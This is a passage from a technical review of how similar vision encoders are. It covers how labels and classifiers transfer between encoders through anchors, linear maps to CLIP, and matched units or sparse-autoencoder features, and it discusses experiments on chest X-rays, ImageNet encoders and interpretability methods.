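Public encoders differ in their data, size, architecture and training objective all at once, so comparing them can't show which of these causes similarity. The researchers trained 101 models that differed in one factor at a time. In the main chest comparison, every model started from DINOv3's weights and trained on the same 121,135 radiographs. The researchers trained each model size three times with each of five objectives, using a different random seed each time.

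The table gives the neighbour overlap between runs that differed only in their seed, and the average AUROC of classifiers trained directly on the embeddings. Both are for the smaller models. The last column gives corrected retention through anchors when a model with that objective received a classifier from another of the 35 chest models.

| Training objective | Overlap between seeds | AUROC without transfer | Corrected retention |
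|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images to reports, as in CLIP | 0.653 | 0.825 | 0.621 |
| Matching two views of an image, as in SimCLR | 0.606 | 0.734 | 0.408 |
| Self-distillation, as in DINO | 0.571 | 0.782 | 0.629 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.411 | 0.776 | 0.422 |
| Label supervision | 0.062 | 0.797 | 0.597 |

Models trained with label supervision were by far the least similar to each other. Two runs with the same data, architecture and starting weights shared fewer than one of an image's ten nearest neighbours. Label-supervised models were also the least similar at both model sizes on tissue slides and under a second chest training recipe. The gap was clear in four of the five settings, but with the larger models on tissue slides it was smaller than the variation among runs with the same objective.

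Yet classifiers transferred to label-supervised models almost as well as to the best group. Models trained to match two views of an image had nearly ten times the overlap between seeds, but kept much less of the classifiers' performance. The pattern held when both models had the same objective, with corrected retention of about 0.6 under label supervision and 0.525 under view matching. Across all 595 pairs of chest models, the correlation between overlap and uncorrected retention was 0.111, which was not significant. These transfers all used anchors, so a linear map might give a different ranking.

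The researchers suggest that a loss over 13 findings constrains only the directions that separate those findings, while the other objectives constrain where every image lies relative to others or how to reconstruct it. This explanation agreed with simulations, but they didn't test it in the trained models. If it is right, two supervised encoders could share the directions for their classes and differ in nearly everything else.

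That would make the good retention under label supervision less reassuring, because the transferred classifiers were for the same 13 findings that the supervised models had learned to predict. By analogy, low overlap with a supervised ResNet is little reason to give up on transferring "zebra", one of its ImageNet classes. It is a stronger reason to doubt that "indoors" will transfer, because the ResNet was never directly trained to predict that label.

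### Tests of similarity measures against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures track differences in what networks can do. They collected networks or layers that varied in some known way, took the most accurate as a reference, and checked whether the representations furthest from the reference also differed most from it in accuracy. The table shows some of the rank correlations for BERT, a language model, and for ResNets trained to classify small photographs.

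| What varied | Behaviour compared | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and training run | Recognizing sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| BERT training run, with components deleted | Recognizing sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| BERT fine-tuning run | Accuracy on unusual sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 |
| ResNet layer and training run | Classifying 100 kinds of object | 0.485 | 0.507 |
| ResNet training run | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 |

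Both measures followed the large differences between BERT's layers well. Neither could predict which of many similar ResNets would cope best with corrupted images.

The test with deleted components resembles the first worked example. Ding and colleagues removed components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, until the change in CKA exceeded the usual difference between two training runs. They had to remove 97% of the components, by which point a linear classifier's accuracy at recognizing sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance crossed the same threshold after 85% of the components were removed, at 70% accuracy. A variant of CCA crossed it after 55%, at 75% accuracy. But this variant was so sensitive to the random seed that it rated the same layer in two training runs as less alike than different layers of one network.

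For vision encoders, the link between similarity and behaviour also depends on the images. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, pairs of encoders with higher CKA had clearly smaller gaps in accuracy on datasets limited to one kind of subject, but the relationship was weak on ImageNet.

No measure is reliably the best. In *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues that tests measures on groups of networks, CKA scored 0.90 and Procrustes 0.71 for ResNet-18s on images from 100 ImageNet classes. For one size of Vision Transformer, CKA scored 0.37 and Procrustes 0.74. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes similar disagreements between studies. In one of them, a measure called GULP tracked networks' behaviour better than CKA or CCA. GULP directly compares the outputs of penalized linear readouts, which is closer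 to what label transfer needs, although it too averages over many targets. Gröger and colleagues, citing a 2024 evaluation by Bo and colleagues among others, note that the choice of measure can change a study's conclusions.

Another limitation is that most of these tests compare how accurate two networks are, which is a poor guide to whether a label will transfer. Two networks can be equally accurate but represent a concept along entirely different directions, and labels transferred well between the X-ray encoders even though their accuracy differed.

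### What each score implies about one label

The table below assumes that the images resemble those the label will describe, and that each similarity score comes with its chance level.

| Score | If it is high | If it is low |
|---|---|---|
| CKA or Procrustes similarity | A label on a high-variance direction will probably transfer. One on a weaker direction may not. | A linear map may still carry the label, because it can rescale directions. |
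| Neighbour overlap | Copying a label from an image's neighbours is more promising if the label is one that neighbours tend to share. | Copying labels from neighbours is risky, but a linear map may still work. |
| CCA, with many more images than dimensions | Most directions have a linear counterpart, though this label's direction may be an exception. | Many directions have no counterpart, though this label's direction may have one. |
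| Stitching accuracy on a task | Labels for the task's own classes have some support if the joining layer learned by matching features. Other labels have very little. | The cause may be the joining layer or its training, so the label may still transfer. |
| Corrected retention of other labels through the same map | Similar labels will probably transfer. A different kind, such as left or right, needs its own test. | The map may need more paired images, or the encoders may differ on those concepts. |
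| AUROC of a new linear classifier for the concept in the receiving encoder | The concept is available to a linear map, although a particular map may still miss it. | The label will probably fail, however similar the encoders are. |

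## Moving labels through a linear map to CLIP

The classifiers that transferred well between X-ray encoders had learned their directions from labelled images, whereas a CLIP label is the embedding of a phrase. Moayeri and colleagues showed in 2023 that a map fitted only on images can also connect phrases to encoders trained without text.

### The method

1. Choose a CLIP model. Moayeri and colleagues used the ViT-B/16 version, whose embeddings have 512 numbers.
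2. Pass the same images through both encoders. Image i then has an embedding zᵢ in the original encoder and uᵢ in CLIP.
3. Find the matrix W and offset b that minimize the average of ‖Wᵀzᵢ + b − uᵢ‖². This is ordinary least squares.
4. Insert the phrase into several templates, such as "a bad photo of the …", embed each result with CLIP's text encoder and average them. Call the average t.
5. For a new image, compute Wᵀz + b and take its cosine similarity with t. To classify the image, choose the phrase with the highest similarity.

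The method appears to move images into CLIP, but it also gives the phrase a direction in the original encoder's own space:

(Wᵀz + b) · t = z · (Wt) + b · t

The term b · t is the same for every image, so scores differ between images only because of their positions along Wt. For a ResNet-50, W has 2,048 rows and 512 columns, so Wt is a list of 2,048 numbers. In the earlier two-dimensional example, fitting a map from encoder B to encoder A gives W = Q and b = 0, so Wt is (0.6, 0.8), the same rotated label as before.

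Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the mapped embedding. This doesn't change how phrases rank for one image, but it can change how images rank for one phrase. In encoder A, the zebra at (2, 1) has a stripe score of 2 and a cosine of 0.89. An image at (1, 0) has a lower score of 1 but a higher cosine of 1. Anyone who uses Wt directly should therefore decide which ranking they want.

### Results for encoders trained on ImageNet

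Moayeri and colleagues tested supervised ResNets and Vision Transformers, ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes to images, and self-supervised networks including DINO. All were trained only on ImageNet, which has about 0.3% as many images as CLIP's training set. Most had roughly 25 million parameters, compared with about 80 million for the CLIP model.

The maps were judged by R² and retained accuracy. R² is the share of the variation in the target's embeddings that the map predicts on new images. It exceeded 0.6 for many pairs and was higher between encoders with similar architectures or training. Retained accuracy is the accuracy of the target's own ImageNet classifier on the mapped embeddings, divided by its usual accuracy. Maps into CLIP did well on this measure, and better than maps out of CLIP. Embeddings mapped from supervised Vision Transformers sometimes gave higher accuracy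 than the target's own embeddings, presumably because they already separated the classes better.

Neither measure is strong evidence of how well a single label transfers. An R² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation unpredicted, and a particular label could depend mostly on that part. The tests with text labels are more direct evidence.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 17 broad groups, such as turtles and lizards | Self-supervised Vision Transformers reached 85%. Guessing would give 6%. |
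| 28 attributes of objects, such as parts and colours | A supervised ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. |
| Digits, handwritten or on buildings | Most encoders were only slightly better than guessing. |
| 11 colours | Most encoders beat CLIP. |

The first two results are good evidence that phrases can transfer to encoders that never saw captions. But both results use images from ImageNet, where the researchers also fitted the map. When they tested photographs from outside ImageNet, accuracy remained high for coarse categories.

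The colour result doesn't show that colour labels transfer well to photographs, because the test used only eleven images, one plain patch per colour. Each image therefore counted for about nine percentage points of the score. On the photographs with labelled attributes, colours were the least reliable labels and object parts the most reliable. Liu and colleagues' matched training runs do suggest, however, that DINO-type training preserves colour better than CLIP's does.

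Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the encoders failed on digits because recognizing digits helps little in understanding ImageNet. The map may also have contributed to the failure, since photographs with few digits give it little chance to learn how CLIP represents them. CLIP struggled with handwritten digits too.

The mapped ResNet-50 embeddings of photographs taken in people's homes were significantly more similar to "indoors" than those of ImageNet photographs. This suggests that a label outside the ResNet's 1,000 classes can transfer. But the comparison is between two whole collections that differ in many ways, so it doesn't show how reliably the label identifies a single indoor photograph.

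The map can also help find words for a direction that has no label. Moayeri and colleagues took the class vectors from three ImageNet classifiers, mapped them to CLIP and used a captioning method based on GPT-2 to produce one word for each. Human judges considered the word relevant to the class's images in 92% of cases for DINO, 94% for a Swin transformer and 95% for ResNet-50. Words for other objects common in the images also counted as relevant, and the word described the main object in only 60% of cases for DINO and 71% for ResNet-50.

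DINO's vector for "water tower", for instance, became "freeway". This might be because the classifier relies on roads in the background, or because of an error in the map or the captioning method. The word alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Evidence on newer encoders

The 2023 tests included neither MAE nor the successors to DINO. Later work with the method has often kept to older encoders. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) used ResNets, a supervised Vision Transformer and the original DINO. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) used ResNet-18 and VGG19, a convolutional network from 2014.

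The case for DINOv2 and DINOv3 is therefore mostly indirect. The stitching and X-ray experiments had good results with these encoders, but they did not keep a text direction fixed, whereas Moayeri and colleagues did.

Newer encoders may do better on written characters. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* compared pictures of printed country names with pictures of other words. In the two largest DINOv3 models, the capital was among a country's ten nearest neighbours 60% of the time, compared with 55% for a CLIP model and 0% for the largest DINOv2. Training on images alone can evidently teach an encoder to distinguish written words, so the poor digit results probably reflect the older encoders' training data more than their lack of captions. However, the experiment didn't test digits or a map to CLIP.

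There is also a way to avoid CLIP for DINOv2 and DINOv3. *dinov3.seg* (2026) describes dino.txt, which freezes the vision encoder and trains a new text encoder to match it, along with a few small transformer blocks. This removes CLIP as a source of error but requires many captioned images, whereas the linear map requires only images.

### Choices that affect the map

A map to CLIP needs many images, but not all of ImageNet. When Moayeri and colleagues mapped three encoders to a SimCLR network, a random fifth of the training images, about 256,000, was roughly enough to reach that network's accuracy. Images from about a third of the classes were also enough. This second result is encouraging for labels whose concepts are missing from the paired images, although a random third of ImageNet's classes still includes many animals and vehicles. A map for X-rays or satellite pictures should be fitted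 on images of that kind.

The training objective also affects which labels transfer well. Instead of predicting CLIP's image embeddings, the map can learn to classify ImageNet photographs using the text embeddings of their class names. When Moayeri and colleagues compared the two approaches on four encoders, training on class names raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on tasks related to ImageNet but lowered it by 11 points on unrelated tasks, such as textures and hair colour. As with model stitching, a map trained for one task can discard information that other labels need, so predicting the full image embedding is better for anyone who doesn't yet know which labels they will want.

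Regularization, a penalty on large weights, can help when there are few images, but it does the most harm to labels that depend on low-variance components. A penalty of strength λ shrinks the weight on a component with variance v to v / (v + λ) of its unpenalized value. At λ = 1, a component with variance 100 keeps 99% of its weight and one with variance 1 keeps half. Moayeri and colleagues used only a light penalty, but they first rescaled each encoder's embeddings to a common overall variance, because very small values made the fit inaccurate.

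#### Mapping images or mapping text

Another option is to fit a map from CLIP to the other encoder and send the phrase through it. Moayeri and colleagues found this less effective and suggested that CLIP's shorter embeddings were the reason. The two procedures give a label different directions, even with unlimited data.

Suppose an encoder's first number measures stripes plus dry grass, and its second measures dry grass alone. Let stripes and grass vary independently and by the same amount. A map from the encoder to CLIP gives "striped" the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the grass and recovers stripes exactly. Now suppose CLIP's embedding records only stripes. A map from CLIP to the encoder gives the direction (1, 0), because striped images have a higher first number on average and an unchanged second number. A plain horse in dry grass therefore gets a high stripe score along this direction.

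Mapping the phrase has another weakness, which follows from the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Gupta and colleagues point out that infinitely many maps can agree on images but give arbitrary results on text. In Moayeri and colleagues' method, only images pass through the map, so the phrase stays in CLIP's space. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) describes methods that start from text, but these train small nonlinear networks to predict a classifier's weights instead of its image embeddings.

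#### The CLIP model and its image–text gap

We can't expect the map to correct CLIP's mistakes about a concept. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that CLIP's concept scores were only 24%, 49% and 59% accurate in three tests of differing difficulty. A phrase is therefore worth testing in CLIP before fitting the map. If CLIP can't tell striped shirts from plain ones, another phrase or another CLIP-like model may help more than a better map.

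The image–text gap can distort the scores even if the phrase and the map are good. CLIP's text embeddings share a large common component, and an image that lies closer to it has a higher similarity to every phrase. Canizales and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting the average image embedding from each image and the average text embedding from each phrase, then scaling the results to unit length. Their text average comes from the 13,000 most frequent words in a large set of captions. Gupta and colleagues found that shifting images onto the texts was harmful, but such a shift, unlike this subtraction, leaves the common component in place.

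With image–caption pairs, one can also fit a second map from CLIP's image embeddings to its text embeddings. Paischer, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Alignment of Vision-language Models for Image Captioning*, mainly used an orthogonal map. They centred and normalized the embeddings, then computed the map directly by orthogonal Procrustes, which took seconds on an ordinary processor. Under the orthogonal constraint, minimizing squared error and maximizing cosine similarity give the same map. In some experiments they used ordinary least squares instead.

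### The map as a bank of probes

The main objection to this method is that the map may learn the labels from CLIP instead of finding them in the other encoder. The map is fitted by least squares, so if someone computed the dot product of t with CLIP's embedding of every training image, then trained a linear regression to predict these scores from the other encoder's embeddings, the regression's weights would be exactly Wt. A linear classifier or regression trained on a frozen encoder is called a probe, so the map in effect provides a probe for any phrase, trained on CLIP's scores.

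Moayeri and colleagues call their classification "zero-shot" because it uses no images labelled with the new classes. But CLIP has implicitly scored every training image for every phrase. If the resulting label works, a linear function can predict CLIP's score from the encoder's output. This doesn't show that the concept is important in the encoder's representation, or that the encoder places images that share the concept near each other.

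*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a sparse feature in CLIP that responded to photographs of car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon crashes. DINOv2 had features for parts of such scenes, like crumpled metal, but no single feature for accidents in all these styles. A linear map might still combine several DINOv2 features into a good "accident" score. The label would be useful for finding pictures of accidents, but it would be misleading as a description of how DINOv2 organizes them.

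#### Restricting the map

Moayeri and colleagues answer that a linear map can do very little by itself. It can weight and add the encoder's numbers, but it can't do the further nonlinear processing that a deep network could use to recognize a concept from raw visual details. For a ResNet-50, the map has only 2,049 adjustable numbers per phrase and is trained on more than a million images, so memorization is unlikely to explain success on new photographs.

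A map fitted on a third of the classes also worked for the others, and the map that predicted whole embeddings did better on unrelated tasks than the one trained on class names. Both results suggest a broad correspondence between encoders rather than a separate one for each concept, but they only show what can be read out. Transferred labels need controls because a linear map can greatly amplify a faint direction, and even an untrained network may retain enough visual information for some probes to succeed.

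A close fit with an orthogonal map is stronger evidence that the encoders are similar, because an orthogonal map can't amplify anything and preserves the distance between every pair of images. If such a map brings the encoder's embeddings close to CLIP's, the two encoders must already have arranged the images in nearly the same way.

The two tests can give very different results, as in the earlier example of two encoders that both measure brightness and stripes, but with the variances of 100 and 1 swapped. A linear map predicts the second encoder perfectly, with an R² of 1, while the best rotation, even with one overall change of scale, has an R² of 0.04. The label "striped" is readable in both encoders, but stripes largely determine the distances between images in only one. Comparing the two R² values therefore shows how much of the linear map's success depends on rescaling some directions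 more than others, and it takes little computation. If the embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, one can first reduce both to the same number of principal components.

The evidence from rotations doesn't yet cover DINO or a supervised ResNet. Gupta and colleagues' models were all trained on captions, and their proof requires two text encoders because it assumes that image–text dot products agree across the two models. Moayeri and colleagues found that the leading principal components matched almost one to one within several families, including CLIP models and self-supervised ResNets, but not among supervised Vision Transformers. These matches within a family don't show that the family's representations are organized like CLIP's.

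Some evidence avoids the objection because it involves no fitted map through which a teacher could have introduced the agreement. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* found that, in the largest DINOv3 models, the direction for a printed word such as "tiger" aligned with the direction for photographs of tigers. This result covers only the names of objects, not labels such as "indoors" or "striped".

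The objection is therefore right about what a successful map proves, but its importance depends on how the map is used. A score that finds the right photographs is enough for searching a collection, whereas explaining a classifier requires knowing whether the classifier uses the concept.

### Labels for the features behind a decision

An encoder's embedding contains information about much more than the object a classifier names. When Yamauchi and colleagues applied Moayeri and colleagues' method to a photograph a classifier had labelled "cat", the best-matching phrase was "cushions". The cushions were in the picture, but they were a poor explanation of the prediction.

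Yamauchi and colleagues' alternative, TEXTER, tries to isolate the relevant features before mapping them:

1. Estimate how much each unit contributed to the predicted class, and select the top six.
2. Generate an artificial image that activates those six units strongly.
3. Pass this image through the classifier's encoder and map its embedding to CLIP with the usual linear map.
4. Compare it with about 130 candidate phrases per class, written by a language model and a vision–language model, and choose the three closest.

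For the cat, TEXTER gave "whisker spots". Transformers needed an extra step because their units tend to mix several features. With ordinary units, the classifier in DINO ViT-S/8 recognized only 8% of the artificial images as the original class. Selecting features from a sparse autoencoder instead raised this to 89%. The same change lowered the figure for a DINO ResNet-50 from 79% to 48%, so it isn't a general improvement.

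To test whether the phrases described what the classifier used, the researchers used a segmentation model to locate the part of the photograph that matched each phrase. They then gradually added the matching regions to a blank image, or deleted them from the original, and recorded the predicted class's score. A good explanation should give a high score for insertion and a low one for deletion. The table lists the insertion score followed by the deletion score for 100 photographs.

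| Classifier | Random candidate phrases | Original method | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.482, 0.300 | 0.481, 0.308 | 0.490, 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 0.508, 0.338 | 0.498, 0.338 | 0.549, 0.288 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.432, 0.319 | 0.447, 0.328 | 0.470, 0.293 |

The original method was hardly better than choosing candidates at random, which supports the distinction between readable and used information. Random choice is a fairly demanding baseline because the candidates were written for the predicted classes. TEXTER did better, though only modestly for ResNet-50. But the phrases from Moayeri and colleagues' method, which addresses a different question from TEXTER, matched the original ImageNet photographs better for every classifier.

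TEXTER's explanations have weaknesses too. The artificial images may look quite unlike the photographs used to fit the map, and the method can only choose phrases from its list of candidates. Yamauchi and colleagues also acknowledge that the deletion test works poorly when several phrases describe the same region. For example, it would be hard to separate "cat body" from "striped pattern" by covering part of a cat.

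To test a concept's role in a classifier's answer, Canizales and colleagues map an image's embedding to CLIP, remove the component for a concept such as "harbour", map the result back and check whether the answer changes. This requires a good map in both directions. Inverting the first map algebraically gave absurd results. After they erased "wheels", a separate probe's score for wheels rose from 0.93 to 10.6. A second map, fitted by least squares from CLIP to the classifier's encoder, was much more stable.

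Even with the second map, erasing "wheels" lowered the wheel score only from 0.92 to 0.79, while erasing "ears" lowered it to 0.84. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence that the classifier ignores a concept, because most of the concept may remain after the edit. A changed prediction is better evidence that the classifier uses the concept, provided that erasing unrelated concepts doesn't have the same effect.

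### Building a classifier from the labels

Another way to ensure that a classifier uses named concepts is to build a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image for a list of concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Moayeri and colleagues built one for ten object classes by scoring mapped ResNet-50 embeddings for 28 attributes and training a linear classifier on the scores. It reached 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% of a linear classifier that received the true attribute labels.

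The 93.8% accuracy doesn't show that the attribute names are right. The final classifier can use any 28 scores that separate the ten classes, even if the "hairy" score measures something else about dogs. The attribute AUROC of 0.8 is better evidence about the names, and it is less impressive.

Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, wanted users to be able to choose the concepts after training. Their model, OpenCBM, doesn't keep the encoder fixed. It trains a ResNet-18 to classify bird species while pulling each image's embedding towards the average CLIP embedding of its species. They then approximate each class vector v as a weighted sum of text embeddings:

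v ≈ α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + … + αₖtₖ

The weight αᵢ is meant to show how much concept i matters for the class. The residual is whatever the chosen concepts can't reproduce, and the method can search a larger list for phrases that match it.

OpenCBM reached 83.3% accuracy on 200 bird species, compared with 79.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 74.3% for the best earlier concept bottleneck. When Tan and colleagues removed the direction for a species' name from the classifier, accuracy on that species fell for about 174 of the 200. This is reasonable evidence that the text directions had become relevant to the classifier, but it isn't evidence about the original ResNet, because they had deliberately moved its embeddings towards CLIP's during training.

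The weights α also need careful interpretation. The full list had 50 phrases for each of 200 species. The classifier reconstructed from a random 5% of these phrases reached 44% accuracy, and the one from a random 10% reached 80%. But 10% is about 1,000 phrases, nearly as many as the 1,024 dimensions of the CLIP model's embeddings. Almost any 1,000 vectors that point in sufficiently different directions could reconstruct most of a class vector, whatever they meant. A short list that reproduces the classifier would be much better evidence that its concepts explain the decision.

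## Moving labels to individual units and sparse features

A linear map to CLIP attaches a phrase to a direction in the encoder's space, and that direction usually involves many units. Researchers sometimes need to label a single unit or sparse feature, for example to understand what a neuron responds to before switching it off, and a good map between the two spaces is not enough for that.

### Why a map of the whole space leaves units unnamed

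In the earlier two-dimensional example, no unit in the rotated encoder B measures stripes alone. If stripes and animal-likeness vary independently and by the same amount, A's stripe unit best matches B's second unit, with a correlation of 0.8. But 36% of that second unit's variance comes from animal-likeness.

The problem gets worse with more dimensions. Suppose A has 768 uncorrelated units of equal variance and B is a random rotation of A. The squared correlations between one of A's units and all 768 of B's add up to 1, so a typical correlation is about 0.04 and the strongest is about 0.12. CKA would be 1 and a fitted rotation would map A onto B exactly, but no unit in B would match any unit in A closely enough to take its label.

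Hidden units just after a nonlinearity are the most promising place to look for matches. A nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, acts on each unit separately, so rotating the units before that step would change the network's output. The individual axes therefore matter in hidden layers, whereas the final embedding often feeds only a linear layer or a dot product, which could compensate for any rotation.

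### Matching units by their activity

1. Run the same images through both encoders and record the activation of every unit. If units have a value at each position in the image, resize the two grids to match and treat each position as a separate observation.
2. Compute the correlation between every unit in A and every unit in B.
3. For each labelled unit in A, find the unit in B with the highest correlation.
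4. Keep the pair only if the unit in A is also the best match for the unit in B.
5. Copy the label.

Here is a small invented example with three labelled units in A.

| Unit in A | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "striped" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| A2, "dry grass" | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| A3, "wheel" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

The best match for "striped" is B1, with a correlation of 0.45, so A1 accounts for only 20% of the variation in B1 (0.45 squared). Suppose that each unit is either on or off, and is on for 5% of images. A correlation of 0.45 then means that A1 is on for 48% of the images that turn B1 on. Even if "striped" describes A1 perfectly, the label would be wrong for more than half of the images that turn B1 on.

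B1 also correlates more highly with "dry grass", so step 4 rejects the pair. B2 matches "striped" almost as well as B1 does. If B1 and B2 are uncorrelated, their best weighted sum has a correlation of √(0.45² + 0.41²) = 0.61 with A1. The label therefore fits a direction in B better than it fits either unit.

Passing step 4 wouldn't make a correlation of 0.45 safe. If B1's correlation with "dry grass" were 0.30, the pair would pass, although A1 and B1 would be no more alike than before. Beating chance isn't enough either. With 10,000 images and 100,000 unrelated units, the best correlation would typically be about 0.04 for normally distributed activations. (Rarely active units can score higher by coinciding on a few images, so it is worth shuffling the images to check.)

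### Rosetta neurons

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, searched for matching units in a supervised ResNet-50, two DINO encoders, an MAE and a CLIP ResNet-50. They linked the encoders through an image generator, correlating its units with each encoder's units on 1,600 generated images. They kept a pair if each unit was among the other's five best matches. When one generator unit had a match in all five encoders, they treated the five matching units as representing the same concept. A label for the CLIP unit could then be applied to the matching DINO or MAE unit.

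Merging near-duplicates typically left around 50 concepts per dataset, including heads, hands, contours and shading. That is very few compared with the 2,048 units in the last layer of ResNet-50 alone. The search would also miss any unit that the encoders share but the generator lacks. Still, the matches included units in MAE, even though its overall arrangement of images is very different from that of other encoders.

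The researchers identified the concepts by eye, which can be misleading. Images generated to activate one unit showed that it responded to the colour red, though it could easily have been mistaken for a hat detector.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted matching units in larger models. They paired image generators with DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and Pixio, which learns by masked autoencoding. Two units matched only if each was the other's best match. The number of matched units grew roughly as N^α, where N is the number of neurons and α was between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have three to five times as many matches, so the matched share would fall to between a third and a half of its earlier value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. DINOv3 didn't follow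 the trend either, perhaps because its training constrains the intermediate features.

Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature at rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. The network has a fixed budget for isolating features in single neurons, and each further improvement in a feature's isolation is worth less. The best allocation gives feature r an isolation of

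s(r) = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The cutoff grows as N^(1/β), so the observed exponents correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. Important features get neurons of their own, which recur in other networks, while the rest share neurons in combinations that differ from one network to another. If this idealised model is roughly right, a label for a common, useful feature is much more likely to find a matching unit than a label for a rare one.

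To check whether units had a single meaning, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each unit most. In OpenCLIP and DINOv2, the share of units it judged to have one coherent meaning rose with model size for matched units and fell for the others. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted whether new images would activate a unit 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so its judgments are reasonably good but fallible. It also judged each unit separately, so these results don't show that two matched units have the same meaning. Because the matching rule sets no minimum correlation, some pairs may have a correlation as low as the 0.45 in the example.

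### Sparse features change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders offer an alternative for units that mix several meanings, but the features they find depend partly on the training run. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) measured this dependence. In each setting, Li trained five autoencoders on the same encoder and images with different random seeds, then paired the features of two autoencoders one-to-one so that their directions agreed as closely as possible.

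For each sampled pair, Li removed the first feature from the encoder's activations and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with its partner. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. The table's last column gives the share of features whose partners passed in all four other autoencoders.

| Encoder and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Passed in all four |
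|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | not computed |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions. The failures among trained autoencoders weren't mainly due to one feature splitting into several. When Li replaced the partner with a weighted sum of all the second autoencoder's features, the number of passes rose only slightly. For SigLIP, it rose from 1,057 to 1,104 of 2,560 pairs.

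Two features can also point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. Li's formula for the mismatch at the edited layer separates these factors:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and strengths are identical, the error is 2 − 2ρ, so ρ must be at least 0.875 to keep the error at or below 0.25. At ρ = 0.45, the error is 1.1, larger than the error of 1 from removing nothing.

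This instability limits, in practice, how many features can be matched between encoders. Separate autoencoders for DINOv2 and CLIP differ in their random seeds as well as their encoders, so they are unlikely to match better than two DINOv2 autoencoders with different seeds. Suppose activity matching links 30% of features between DINOv2 and CLIP, and 40% between two seeds on DINOv2. Most of the unmatched features would then be due to the autoencoders rather than to a difference between the encoders. Anyone reporting a match rate between encoders should therefore report the rate between seeds, using the same measure. Halving the number of features at layer 11 of DINOv2 raised the match rate between seeds from 41% to 70%, though a smaller set may leave out finer concepts.

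A feature's name might be more stable than its effect. Li tried naming features after the object categories outlined in a set of photographs, but more than nine in ten features fitted no category. When both features in a pair had a name, the names almost always agreed, including in 29 of the 30 pairs that had failed the output test. The cases are too few and the categories too broad for us to learn much about a label such as "striped".

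### Training one autoencoder on several encoders

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one shared set of 6,144 features on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised Vision Transformer, which avoids having to match separate sets. At each training step, the researchers choose one encoder at random, convert its activations into a sparse code, and use that code to reconstruct the activations of all three. Every feature has a counterpart in each encoder by construction. The researchers named the features by eye from heat maps, so they didn't test whether a text label would transfer.

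They first measured how evenly each feature's activity was divided among the encoders. Over 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three. But a feature could be active on 1,000 patches in each encoder and get a perfect score without ever being active on the same patch in two of them.

How often a feature is active in all three encoders at once matters more for labels. Of the patches where a feature was active in DINOv2, 27% also activated it in both other encoders. The figure was 33% for the supervised network and 34% for SigLIP. It rose to 50–80% for roughly the 100 features that contributed most to reconstruction, so labels on those features are good candidates for transfer. For a typical feature, most of the patches that support its label in SigLIP would not activate it in both of the other encoders. Even a shared feature can differ in meaning between encoders. When the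 researchers generated images to activate a "brown grass" feature, the images for some encoders included birds.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared features with those from autoencoders trained on each encoder separately. The proportion with a reasonably similar counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.5) was 23% for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the supervised network. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. That may be true, but their baseline was random vectors, and Li found that two autoencoders trained separately on the same encoder can also differ a good deal. Joint training aligns the encoders within one run, but a second run might still produce a different set of features.

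### Naming a unit from the images that activate it

A unit can get a text label without having a counterpart in CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, compare its activity directly with CLIP's scores for words:

1. Choose a set of unlabelled probe images and a list of candidate words, and use CLIP to score every image against every word.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each image.
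3. Choose the word whose scores best fit the images that activate the unit.

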